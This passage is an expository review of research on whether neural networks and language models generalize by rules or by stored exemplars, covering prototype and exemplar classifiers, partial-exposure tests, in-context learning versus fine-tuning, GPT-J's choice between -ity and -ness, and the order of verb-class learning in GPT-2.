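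A network can also supply features of this kind for new photographs. In *Using Deep-Learning Representations of Complex Natural Stimuli as Input to Psychological Models*, Sanders and Nosofsky (2018) trained networks to predict a rock's position on eight dimensions derived from people's similarity judgments. The networks' predictions explained 77 percent of the variation in the positions of rocks they had not seen. An exemplar model using the networks' output for a completely new set of rocks closely matched people's average accuracy on old and new items in three conditions. However, this comparison covered only six averages, and the model had two adjustable parameters.

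### Learning features and categories together

Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced a network's last layer with a set of points in its feature space, called centers, and classified each image by its similarity to each category's centers. They trained the features and centers together, using only the official CIFAR-10 labels, instead of taking features from an already trained classifier. A network with one center per category is a prototype model, and one with 5,000, the number of training images per category, is their version of an exemplar model. Their "mixture" models use an intermediate number of centers.

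They then measured how well each network's probabilities matched people's answers in CIFAR-10H. If 60 percent of people call an image a dog and 40 percent a cat, a network that gives these probabilities has an error of 0.67, while one that gives 99 percent for dog and 1 percent for cat has an error of 1.85. The table shows averages over ten training runs for two network designs.

| Last layer | All-CNN, accuracy (%) | All-CNN, error against people | ResNet, accuracy (%) | ResNet, error against people |
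|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3 | 0.78 | 90.3 | 0.88 |
| Prototype | 92.3 | 0.55 | 90.3 | 0.72 |
| Mixture | 92.5 | 0.45 | 90.4 | 0.72 |
| Exemplar | 92.1 | 0.57 | 90.2 | 0.74 |

All three alternatives matched people much better than the standard networks did, with almost no change in accuracy. The prototype and exemplar versions were again close, but their order reversed in the best All-CNN runs, where the error was 0.53 for prototypes and 0.48 for exemplars. A mixture with about ten centers per category matched people best in All-CNN, which suggests that several local averages may describe a category better than one. In ResNet, though, the mixture was no better than a single prototype.

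The exemplar version also differs from a memory of individual images. Its centers start where the untrained network places the training images, but training moves them, so they may not correspond to any image by the end.

Category labels shaped the features in all these networks. Newer vision models can learn features without labels, which would make the comparison fairer. BiGAN was an early example, but its features predicted people's answers too poorly to decide between prototypes and exemplars. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that a model trained without labels learned prototypes for recognizable themes, such as faces, zebras, tennis and crowds. That result concerns whether the images that activate each prototype belong together. Comparing prototypes with exemplars would also require testing how well each predicts people's answers to individual images, as Battleday and his coauthors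 did with the older networks.

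## Testing whether neural networks follow a rule or overall resemblance

Models built on a neural network's features can predict how people classify photographs, but they don't show how the network itself treats a new item. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, tested this with a method borrowed from psychology. They trained a learner on some combinations of features, then tested how it classified a combination they had left out. The method uses only the learner's answers, so it works for people, simple statistical models and neural networks.

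### Three ways to train on colored shapes

In the illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects are called "fep", whatever their shape. The test item is always a green circle, which the learner has never seen, but the training differs across three conditions.

In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", then has to name a green circle. Color and shape predict the name equally well, so a learner who follows a rule might have learned either "green means dax" or "circle means fep". To a learner who goes by overall resemblance, the green circle is equally similar to both items, so this condition shows only which feature the learner prefers. People tend to extend names by shape, so most would probably say "fep".

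In the zero-shot condition, the learner sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), but no circles, and then has to label a green circle. A rule follower says "dax" because only color distinguishes the two diamonds. A resemblance follower also says "dax", because the circle shares its color with the green diamond and has nothing in common with the purple one.

In the partial-exposure condition, the learner sees all three items: the green diamond (dax), the purple circle (fep) and the purple diamond (fep). Feps now come in both shapes, so a rule follower concludes that shape doesn't matter and calls the green circle a dax. A resemblance follower is still undecided, because the green circle has the same color as the dax and the same shape as one fep, and shares neither with the purple diamond.

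Medin and Schaffer's context model can represent a learner that relies on overall resemblance. The table assumes that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. After partial exposure, for example, the probability of "dax" is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.45.

| Condition | Training items | Rule follower's answer | Context model, probability of "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the preferred feature | 0.50 |
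| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | 0.83 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | 0.45 |

### The exemplar-versus-rule score

A learner might fail after partial exposure simply because it never learned the colors or can't cope with an unfamiliar shape. Dasgupta and her coauthors therefore used the zero-shot condition as a baseline:

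score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

A perfect rule follower scores 0. A learner that is always right after zero-shot training and guesses after partial exposure scores 0.5. A learner can score higher only if it does worse than guessing after partial exposure, which can happen if the irrelevant feature is easier for it to learn. Cue-conflict accuracy minus 0.5 separately measures this preference between features.

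The partial-exposure training included as many green diamonds as purple items of both shapes combined, to keep the two names equally common. A context model that stores every presentation would then give "dax" a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.45, so the balancing makes it look slightly more like a rule follower than it is.

### Linear models, Gaussian processes and small networks

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the score on learners whose methods they understood. The items were points in a plane, scattered around four centers, one for each combination of features. A linear model, which can separate categories only with a straight line, scored near zero. Gaussian processes, which predict a new item's category from its similarity to the training items, scored high. Their scores were highest when similarity fell quickly with distance, so that only close neighbors counted.

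Neural networks scored in between. A network with one layer of 16 units scored higher than one with two units, but about the same as a deeper network with as many units. A network apparently needs some flexibility to depart from the simple rule, but more flexibility doesn't always raise the score.

Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the irrelevant feature and the category, because every circle in training is a fep. To test whether this correlation alone explained the errors, the researchers built other training sets with the same correlation but different proportions of the combinations. Accuracy was then much closer to the zero-shot level, so the correlation alone doesn't determine the answers. However, these sets included some items with the combination used in the test, which would have given a resemblance follower close matches, so both kinds of learner could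 benefit from the changed training.

### Film reviews and faces

In the first test on real data, a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and equally often in both kinds. After training on reviews that never contained the word, the network correctly classified 84 percent of test reviews that did. In the partial-exposure condition, "film" appeared in training only in reviews of one kind, and the test used reviews of the other kind that contained it. Accuracy fell to 30.1 percent, for a score of 0.54.

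Part of this drop comes from the network's bias toward an easy feature. The network was right only 19.7 percent of the time in the cue-conflict condition, so one word was easier for it to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. Its higher accuracy after partial exposure shows that it used sentiment to some extent.

The image test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as blond hair and lipstick. Networks of many sizes learned one attribute while another served as the irrelevant feature. Across six pairs of attributes, accuracy was never reliably better after partial exposure than after zero-shot training. The score depended on which attribute was easier to learn, but a line fitted across the pairs implied a positive score even when both were equally easy. Network size made no difference.

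Blond men are rare in CelebA, so training on the unmodified dataset resembles partial exposure. A small network trained to recognize men correctly classified 60.2 percent of unseen blond men when its training data included blond women, and 75.1 percent when the researchers removed the blond women. When the task was to recognize blond hair, removing men with other hair colors raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8 to 68.2 percent. The removed photographs had correct labels, and the decision rule from zero-shot training would have classified them without extra error, so a network following that rule would have gained nothing from their removal. Resemblance can be the better guide when a category has genuine exceptions, which is one reason memorizing rare cases can be useful.

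### Using few features is different from storing no examples

Dasgupta and her coauthors call a decision rule-based if it uses few features and exemplar-based if it uses many. Their score measures this difference, but it doesn't measure whether the learner stores examples, which distinguishes exemplar theories from competing theories in psychology.

An exemplar model that attends almost only to color would look like a rule follower. Suppose a color mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.01 and a shape mismatch by 0.9. The context model then gives "dax" a probability of 0.99 after zero-shot training and 0.98 after partial exposure, so its score is about 0.01. It still stores only individual items, as in the earlier example of two stored items with different attention weights.

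Kruschke's ALCOVE could learn such attention weights from the partial-exposure items. The green diamond, which differs from the purple diamond only in color, supports the wrong category for it, while the purple circle, which differs only in shape, supports the right one, so the model shifts attention to color. People in this condition usually answer as if they were following a rule, but they could be using stored examples and learned attention.

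A learner can also score well above zero without storing any examples. Dasgupta and her coauthors gave a linear model a third feature, the product of the other two, which let it treat particular combinations differently, and its score rose clearly above zero. Adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero brought the score back to zero. The model stored only a few weights with or without the penalty, but the penalty changed how many features it used.

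*How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) warns more generally against inferring a mechanism from successful generalization. A high score does show that irrelevant features affect a learner's decisions, which helps predict its errors on new combinations of features.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

A transformer can learn from examples through training, which changes its weights. It can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to compare the two in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

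They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items with two features. To test learning from weights, they kept each item's label fixed throughout training and made the examples in the prompt irrelevant. In all ten training runs, the transformers then classified the held-out combination entirely by the rule.

To test learning from the prompt, the researchers changed the items and labels with every training sequence, so the model had to find the answer in that sequence's examples. They then gave it a prompt with the three partial-exposure combinations and asked about the fourth. The model chose the two competing labels equally often, as it would if it were following overall resemblance. A third label in the prompt helped show that it wasn't choosing at random.

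Chan and her coauthors argued that this training favored neither strategy, because either would solve the training problems. But the prompt in those problems always contained examples of the same kind of item as the question, so the model only needed to find a match. When they instead trained a transformer on partial-exposure problems whose correct answers followed the rule, it learned to apply the rule to new prompts.

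The result for weights doesn't extend to all networks. The networks trained on film reviews and faces also stored what they learned in their weights, yet irrelevant features strongly affected their answers. The two studies used different network designs and data, and neither shows which of these explains why their results differed.

Chan and her coauthors also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, trained on text from the web. Its prompts described colored shapes with invented names. When color was the useful feature, a red triangle and a red square were both "hib", a blue square was "fep", and the model had to name a blue triangle. A control prompt left out the red square, so that neither feature was more useful than the other, and the model tended to choose the name by color. With the full prompts, the model used the useful feature more than it had in the control, whether that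 was color or shape, so its answers were partly rule-based. The effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights and practically absent in one with 1 billion.

The researchers suggested that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn to use them. This explanation fits the results, but making the small transformers larger did not make them more rule-based, and comparing three sizes of language model can't separate the effect of size from other effects of training.

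### Follow-ups with later language models

Later studies compared prompts with fine-tuning, which is further training of a model already trained on a large body of text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts both ways. In one test, the facts linked the names of fictional celebrities to descriptions, always with the name first. When asked to choose the name that matched a description, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, because it preferred names that had come after descriptions elsewhere in its training. With all the facts in its prompt, the model was nearly always right.

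The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for comparisons between invented creatures, and minimal for categories about which the model had learned only one fact. Fine-tuning also allowed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these inferences to the training data, fine-tuning sometimes worked better than the prompt. These tests measure what a model can infer from a fact, not how many features it uses to classify something, but they still count against a broad claim that learning from weights produces general rules.

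Learning from examples in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 models with up to 13 billion weights and tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually worked better for new strings from the same language. For strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the language was close to the training language.

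The closest successor to the 2022 comparison is *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Models learned to sort pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with meaningless names. Llama3-8B, the main model, reached similar accuracy with in-context learning and fine-tuning but generalized differently. With a few examples in the prompt, it tended to give a new pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also favored boundaries that depended on which number was larger, a comparison it had probably learned from ordinary text. Qwen3 and Gemma3 models showed similar tendencies.

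The order of the examples could override their content. When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt, Llama3-8B gave every new pair the same label, apparently because it was continuing the alternation. It even mislabeled pairs whose correct labels were in the prompt. So a model learning from a prompt can follow a rule, resemblance or an accidental pattern, depending on how the examples are arranged.

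Confavreux and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. After fine-tuning, the activity for different pairs fell into two groups, one per class, and much of the other information about the numbers disappeared. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the activity still distinguished individual pairs. Fine-tuning thus acted like strong attention weights, which make items in the same category look alike. They did not test whether these differences in activity caused the differences in generalization.

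*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* compares six models that make predictions from tables of data and reports that equally accurate ones could generalize in quite different ways. The models' early layers behaved more like exemplar models, and their deeper layers behaved more like rule-based models.

The preference for one feature over another also varies across models and with how the examples are presented. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave the cue-conflict test to versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. The models mostly favored shape, especially when the examples were pictures, whereas the 2022 language model had favored color. When the examples were in words, the models tended to favor whichever feature came first in the description. A partial-exposure test therefore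 needs a baseline from the same model with the same wording.

More recent models can follow rules more strictly than people do. In the number game, people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people used both rules and closeness to the numbers they had seen, while GPT-o1-mini relied heavily on rules. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalized less systematically. An example in *CogGym* (2026) gives the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and asks whether 41 is likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. Only two of eleven people agreed, perhaps because 41 lies outside the teens and thirties. *CogGym* includes this example because models and people disagreed so strongly, so it doesn't show how often the models behave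 this way.

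## How GPT-J chooses between -ity and -ness for invented words

Tests with held-out combinations of features show how many features a network uses, but not whether it generalizes like an exemplar model. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. They trained a rule model and an exemplar model on words from GPT-J's training text, then checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices between -ity and -ness for invented words.

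The language model was GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It has about six billion weights, which is small by current standards. Its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often any word occurred in it and check that their invented words did not appear there.

### Adjectives with two possible nouns

English turns many adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness. The adjective's ending often determines which suffix it takes, so *available* becomes *availability* and *selfish* becomes *selfishness*. Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less predictable. *Sensitive* usually becomes *sensitivity*, but *manipulative* becomes *manipulativeness* far more often than *manipulativity*. This variation can help show whether a model uses rules or analogy, which make the same predictions about a fully regular pattern. Most earlier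 studies had tested language models on regular patterns, such as matching a verb to its subject.

The rule model was Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner. The exemplar model was the GCM, which here compares the sounds of a new adjective with those of stored ones. Hofmann and colleagues trained both on the adjectives in -able, -ish, -ive and -ous that occur in the Pile together with a noun in -ity or -ness. They trained one version of each model on types, counting each noun once, and another on tokens, counting every occurrence.

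They then generated 50 invented adjectives with each ending, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. They counted GPT-J as choosing *cormasivity* over *cormasiveness*, for example, if it gave *cormasivity* the higher probability. Because the wording of a prompt can change a language model's answers, they averaged the results over twelve different prompts.

The table shows how many nouns of each kind the Pile contains and how often each model agreed with GPT-J, in percent.

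| Ending | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The models tie on -able and -ish because every one of them always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J also chose -ness after -ish in all but two cases, *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, which both came from the same prompt.

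For -ous, the token version of the GCM agreed with GPT-J significantly more often than any other model did. For -ive, its lead over the better rule model was not significant. Both leads are small, at about two of the 50 adjectives for -ous and one of the 50 for -ive.

The GCM's advantage also depends on counting tokens. When both models count types, the rule model agrees with GPT-J more often on both variable endings. The result therefore supports a particular kind of analogy, in which a common word counts for much more than a rare one.

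### How the models handle *pepulative*

The nonce adjective *pepulative* shows how the models reach different answers. In both versions of the rule model, the most reliable applicable rule adds -ity after -tive, so they predicted *pepulativity*. The GCM is more sensitive to close neighbors. Among the Pile's nouns formed from adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, and the type version of the GCM also predicted -ity.

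However, one of the closest neighbors is *manipulative*. The Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. The type version counts each noun once, so *manipulative* supports both endings equally, but in the token version it supports -ness 59 times as strongly as -ity. Several other close neighbors also have common nouns in -ness, and the token version chose *pepulativeness*, as GPT-J did.

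The agreement doesn't prove that GPT-J's answer depended on *manipulative*. A direct test would be to retrain GPT-J without the word *manipulativeness* and see whether its choice changed.

### Frequency effects on real words

GPT-J might still use a rule for regular endings such as -ish and analogy only for variable ones, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. Hofmann and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 48,995 real adjectives with ten endings.

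GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile for 89.5 percent of these adjectives. The figure was 84.2 percent for -ive and 78.8 percent for -ous. These two endings don't reliably predict the right noun, so GPT-J's weights probably hold information about many individual nouns. The match is less informative for regular endings such as -able, because a model that always added -ity would match the Pile on at least 90 percent of those adjectives, slightly more than GPT-J's 89.6 percent.

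The researchers then took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. They compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If GPT-J formed *selfishness* by a rule, it would not need to store the word, so its frequency should make no difference. But GPT-J's preference was stronger for the frequent nouns, and this held for all ten endings and all twelve prompts.

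The effect of frequency was larger for endings that split more evenly between -ity and -ness. How evenly they split accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the effect. An exemplar model predicts this too. All the neighbors of an adjective in -ish take -ness, so a strong memory of its own noun adds little. Among the neighbors of an adjective in -ive, some take -ity and others take -ness, so the memory of its own noun matters more.

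Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these endings. Their evidence counts against a model that forms regular nouns by rule without storing them. But a model could memorize common nouns and still use a rule for new adjectives. Training a model to predict text raises the probability of common words, however the model handles new ones. The frequency effect comes from words in GPT-J's training data, so it is evidence about recall and doesn't show how GPT-J forms *friquishness* from *friquish*.

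The two odd nouns in -ishity are better, though limited, evidence on that point. The 2024 preprint by Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, which has the same title as the published paper, suggests that earlier parts of these words influenced GPT-J's choice. A strict rule for -ish would ignore everything before that ending.

### People count types and language models count tokens

To compare people with GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues had 22 native English speakers choose nouns for the same nonce adjectives, with eleven speakers judging each adjective. They also tested GPT-4, but they could not see its probabilities, so they asked it which noun it preferred. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked the same noun as most speakers.

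| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72 | 68 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| -ous | 56 | 52 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

The type version of the GCM matched people best. On the variable endings, both language models did worse than all the simpler models. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because the language models count tokens where people count types.

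Counting tokens instead of distinct nouns can reverse which suffix is more common for an adjective ending. For adjectives in -ous, the Pile has more distinct nouns in -ness than in -ity. But a few of the -ity nouns are very common, so by the preprint's averages, -ity nouns occur about 7.5 million times in total, compared with 5.9 million for -ness nouns.

Another test used 2,835 rare words that people had rated for familiarity. People generally rated words with recognizable parts, such as *precancellation*, as more familiar than other rare words, whereas GPT-J gave such words lower probabilities. Across a longer list of 19,320 words, frequency explained 75 percent of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but only 37 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Probability is not quite the same as familiarity, though, because it measures how likely a word is to come next, and a rare word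 can be unlikely even if its parts are easy to recognize.

The human choices are also an unreliable standard for the variable endings, because the speakers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement in the preprint was 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous. With only eleven judgments per adjective, replacing a few speakers could have changed many of the majorities. The speakers also chose -ity slightly more often than -ness after -ous, although -ness has more types. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some people may treat -osity as a single ending.

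People also respond to token frequency to some extent. In *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues (2025) taught people artificial languages in three experiments and found that higher type frequency and higher token frequency each made them more likely to extend a plural ending to new words. The difference between people and language models may therefore be one of degree.

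The evidence about GPT-4 is weaker still. The token version of the GCM matched GPT-4's choices on 80 percent of the -ous adjectives, compared with 76 percent for the token version of the rule model. On the -ive adjectives, the GCM matched only 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

### Limits of the evidence for analogy

The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, describes GPT-J as behaving as if it had a memory trace of every example of every word in its training. The results for invented adjectives support a weaker claim. Even the best of the simpler models failed to predict about 30 percent of GPT-J's choices on the variable endings. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because GPT-J's choice for a word could change with the prompt, while each simpler model gave only one answer per word. The rest could come from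 a kind of analogy that the GCM doesn't capture, or from something else.

The study also tested only one kind of rule learner, which follows the single most reliable rule that applies to a word. A learner that combined evidence from several rules might have matched GPT-J's choices better, so the GCM's small lead doesn't count against rules in general.

Hofmann and colleagues compared how well each model matched GPT-J separately, so their results don't show whether rules would have added anything to the GCM. *Evaluating an ensemble model of linguistic categorization on three variable morphological patterns* (Rácz, Rebrus and Tóth, 2024) tested whether the GCM and the rule learner together predicted Hungarian speakers' answers better than either did alone. The answers came from an earlier study, which used 162 nonce words for each of three patterns. Each model explained some answers that the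 other missed for two patterns of verb endings, but only the GCM helped for the third pattern, which involved noun endings.

### Pooling a word with its class

Frequency effects can also arise in a learner that stores class averages. To estimate something about one member of a group, statisticians often combine that member's own record with the group's average, a method called partial pooling. The weight on the member's own record is:

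w = (n ÷ v) ÷ (n ÷ v + 1 ÷ u)

Here n is the number of observations of that member, v is how much those observations vary, and u is how much the members of the group differ from one another. The group's average gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

Suppose that 35 percent of the nouns formed from -ive adjectives end in -ness, and that one adjective's noun has ended in -ness every time it occurred. If v is 0.25 and u is 0.05, w rises from 0.17 after one occurrence to 0.95 after 100, and the learner's estimated probability that this adjective takes -ness rises from 0.46 to 0.97. For a regular ending, suppose that 99 percent of the nouns end in -ness and that the adjectives barely differ, with u at 0.001. The estimate then rises only from 0.990 to 0.993 between one occurrence and 100.

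This learner reproduces both of GPT-J's frequency effects. Its preference is stronger for frequent nouns, and frequency matters more when the ending varies. But for a new adjective, it would use only the average for the class, which is an abstraction.

In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) found that a transformer can behave much like this. The experiment used GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, and an artificial language of three-part strings. Each string began with one of 110 new symbols, continued with X or Y, and ended in A or B. Ten of the opening symbols always came before one middle symbol, and the remaining hundred always came before the other. Each opening symbol had its own tendency to lead to A or B, on top of the tendency it shared with its group.

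After one pass through the strings, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all the opening symbols in a group alike. With more training it began to distinguish them, while its predictions for rare symbols stayed closer to the group's average. It relied less on the average when the symbols in a group behaved differently, and more when the group contained more symbols. The number of types therefore affected how far GPT-2 generalized, though less than in the statistical method. This is evidence against the idea that transformers respond only to tokens.

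GPT-2's predictions were most accurate after eleven passes. By the fortieth pass, it relied on the group's average no more for rare symbols than for common ones. Kapatsinski suspects that large language models similarly come to depend too much on rare, specific contexts, compared with people. That could help explain why GPT-4 matched people less well than GPT-J did, but nobody has tested this on the suffixes. Kapatsinski also notes that most real adjectives strongly favor either -ity or -ness, while the symbols in the experiment had milder preferences.

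What a network has learned about a word may be inseparable from what it has learned about the word's class. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) argue in *Exemplars in Disguise* that the same weights can hold both. If they are right, the frequency effects show that GPT-J retains information about individual nouns, but do not show how much it has also learned about each ending.

### Tests on newer models

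Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a newer model, though other studies have tested newer models on invented words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, still list suffixes such as -ness as a subject for future work.

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found more rule-like behavior in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They studied the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the first sound of the next word, as in *an hour* and *a university*. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. In all three models, one combination of these numbers separated the words that take *an* from those that take *a*, including nearly all those with misleading spellings.

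Kim and Lee then made up 500 words by generating such lists at random. When they changed only the one combination in these words, the models' average preference switched from *a* to *an*. This fits the definition of a rule as a condition on few features, though Kim and Lee don't claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. A GCM with nearly all its attention on the first sound would give the same answers. The choice between *a* and *an* is also very regular, so it is closer to the case of -ish than to that of -ive.

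Other results suggest that language models still generalize differently from people. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people could use new verbs correctly by relying on the relation between active and passive sentences, without help from meaning. Language models consistently did worse on passive sentences than on active ones.

Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) found in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* that larger models could interpret invented words in familiar sentence patterns but did not learn which patterns to avoid. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and they also avoid putting invented adjectives of this kind before a noun. Even the largest models did not avoid this position for invented adjectives. People seem to learn the restriction because many similar adjectives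 are missing from that position. Hofmann and colleagues think language models miss this kind of pattern across types.

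## Whether language models learn classes or single words first

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J after training. Researchers can also save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and test each one. If a network learns that *give* and *sell* belong to one class of verbs and *go* and *walk* to another, testing these checkpoints might show whether it learned the classes before or after it learned how each verb behaves.

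Researchers have long disagreed about whether children learn classes or single words first. Some think children form general patterns early, because they say things like "you can't happy me" and can infer something about an invented verb from the structure of a sentence. Others point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with, as if they memorized examples first and formed classes later.

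*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) describes a measure called overlap, the share of nouns that a child uses with both *a* and *the*. Children's overlap is usually 20 to 40 percent, well below the figure for their caregivers. Low overlap doesn't by itself show that children have only memorized particular combinations, although some researchers drew that conclusion. Even a speaker who combines the words freely can have low overlap, because a noun that occurs only once in a recording can't occur with both. In 2013 Charles Yang worked out how much overlap to expect from such a speaker.

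### Verb classes in GPT-2

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning studied whether GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, learns classes or single words first. They used 450 checkpoints from 400,000 training steps, where each step adjusts the weights after one batch of text. They took real sentences containing one of 103 verbs, cut them off after *to the* or *with the*, and recorded the model's probability for every possible next word. After *gave ... to the*, a recipient such as *family* is likely, while after *went to the*, a place such as *airport* is likely. They compared only classes that take the same preposition, so that the preposition couldn't explain any difference.

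| Class | Examples | Verbs | Sentences | Preposition | When class differences appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | *give*, *sell* | 35 | 1,841 | *to* | About 50 steps before differences within the class |
| Motion | *go*, *walk* | 36 | 1,942 | *to* | About 50 steps before differences within the class |
| Reciprocal | *speak*, *meet* | 16 | 465 | *with* | At the same time |
| Spray-load | *spray*, *load* | 16 | 404 | *with* | At the same time |

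Jian and Manning averaged the predictions for each verb and measured how much two verbs differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

P and Q are the predictions for the two verbs, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. D is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. Suppose only *family* and *airport* could come next. If the first verb gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8, D is 0.19. If the second gives them 0.7 and 0.3 instead, D is 0.007.

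The researchers took a rise in the average divergence between verbs of the same class as a sign that the model was learning about single verbs. To detect class learning, they tested statistically whether a verb diverged more from verbs of the other class than from those of its own. Verbs within a class never diverged from each other before the classes did. Differences between classes peaked at around step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, while verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training. Two more runs from different starting weights gave the same pattern.

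The 50-step lead is a single checkpoint, the smallest lead that could be detected. The models came from the research center Stanford CRFM (2021), which released more than 600 checkpoints from each training run and saved one every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000.

To test whether the text alone would produce this order, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts the words occurring with each verb. It showed the reverse order: the dative verbs first diverged from one another, because each had occurred with different words, and the two classes separated only after the dative verbs had become more alike. Jian and Manning took the contrast as evidence that GPT-2 is biased toward learning abstractions, and offered it as a reply to Ambridge, who had treated language models as support for exemplar theories.

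They found similar results for two kinds of sentence structure. GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't before step 100. It began to distinguish relative clauses, such as "the person that they sold the land to", only after about step 1,000. Differences between single sentences never appeared before differences between classes. But GPT-2 did not learn relative clauses for all verbs at once. The median starting point was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs, so it learned something narrower than a general rule for relative clauses.

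### Memorizers that seem to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied with simulated learners that cannot represent a class. Each learner keeps a separate record for each of 71 verbs, so what it learns about one verb doesn't affect the others. The input divides the verbs into two classes, as in Jian and Manning's first comparison. Each verb has 50 preferred words from a vocabulary of 1,000. It shares some of these with all the other verbs and some only with verbs in its class, and the rest are mostly unique to it.

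After n observations of a verb, the learner estimates the probability that word t comes next as:

P(t) = (count of t + k) ÷ (n + kV)

V is the vocabulary size, and k controls smoothing. The learner behaves as if it had already seen every word k times with every verb, so one observation changes its estimates a lot when k is small and very little when k is large. For each value of k, the table shows the percentage of 5,400 runs in which each kind of difference appeared first.

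| k | Classes first | Single verbs first | Same time | Not both detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

A learner that only memorizes can therefore show either order. Jian and Manning's counting baseline used a k of 0.5, so its result doesn't apply to all memorizers.

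The order changes because the two kinds of difference have to meet different criteria. Differences between single verbs count once the average divergence within a class stays above 0.01, an absolute threshold. Class differences count once at least 10 percent of the verbs pass the statistical test, which is relative because it depends only on which divergences are larger, however small they all are.

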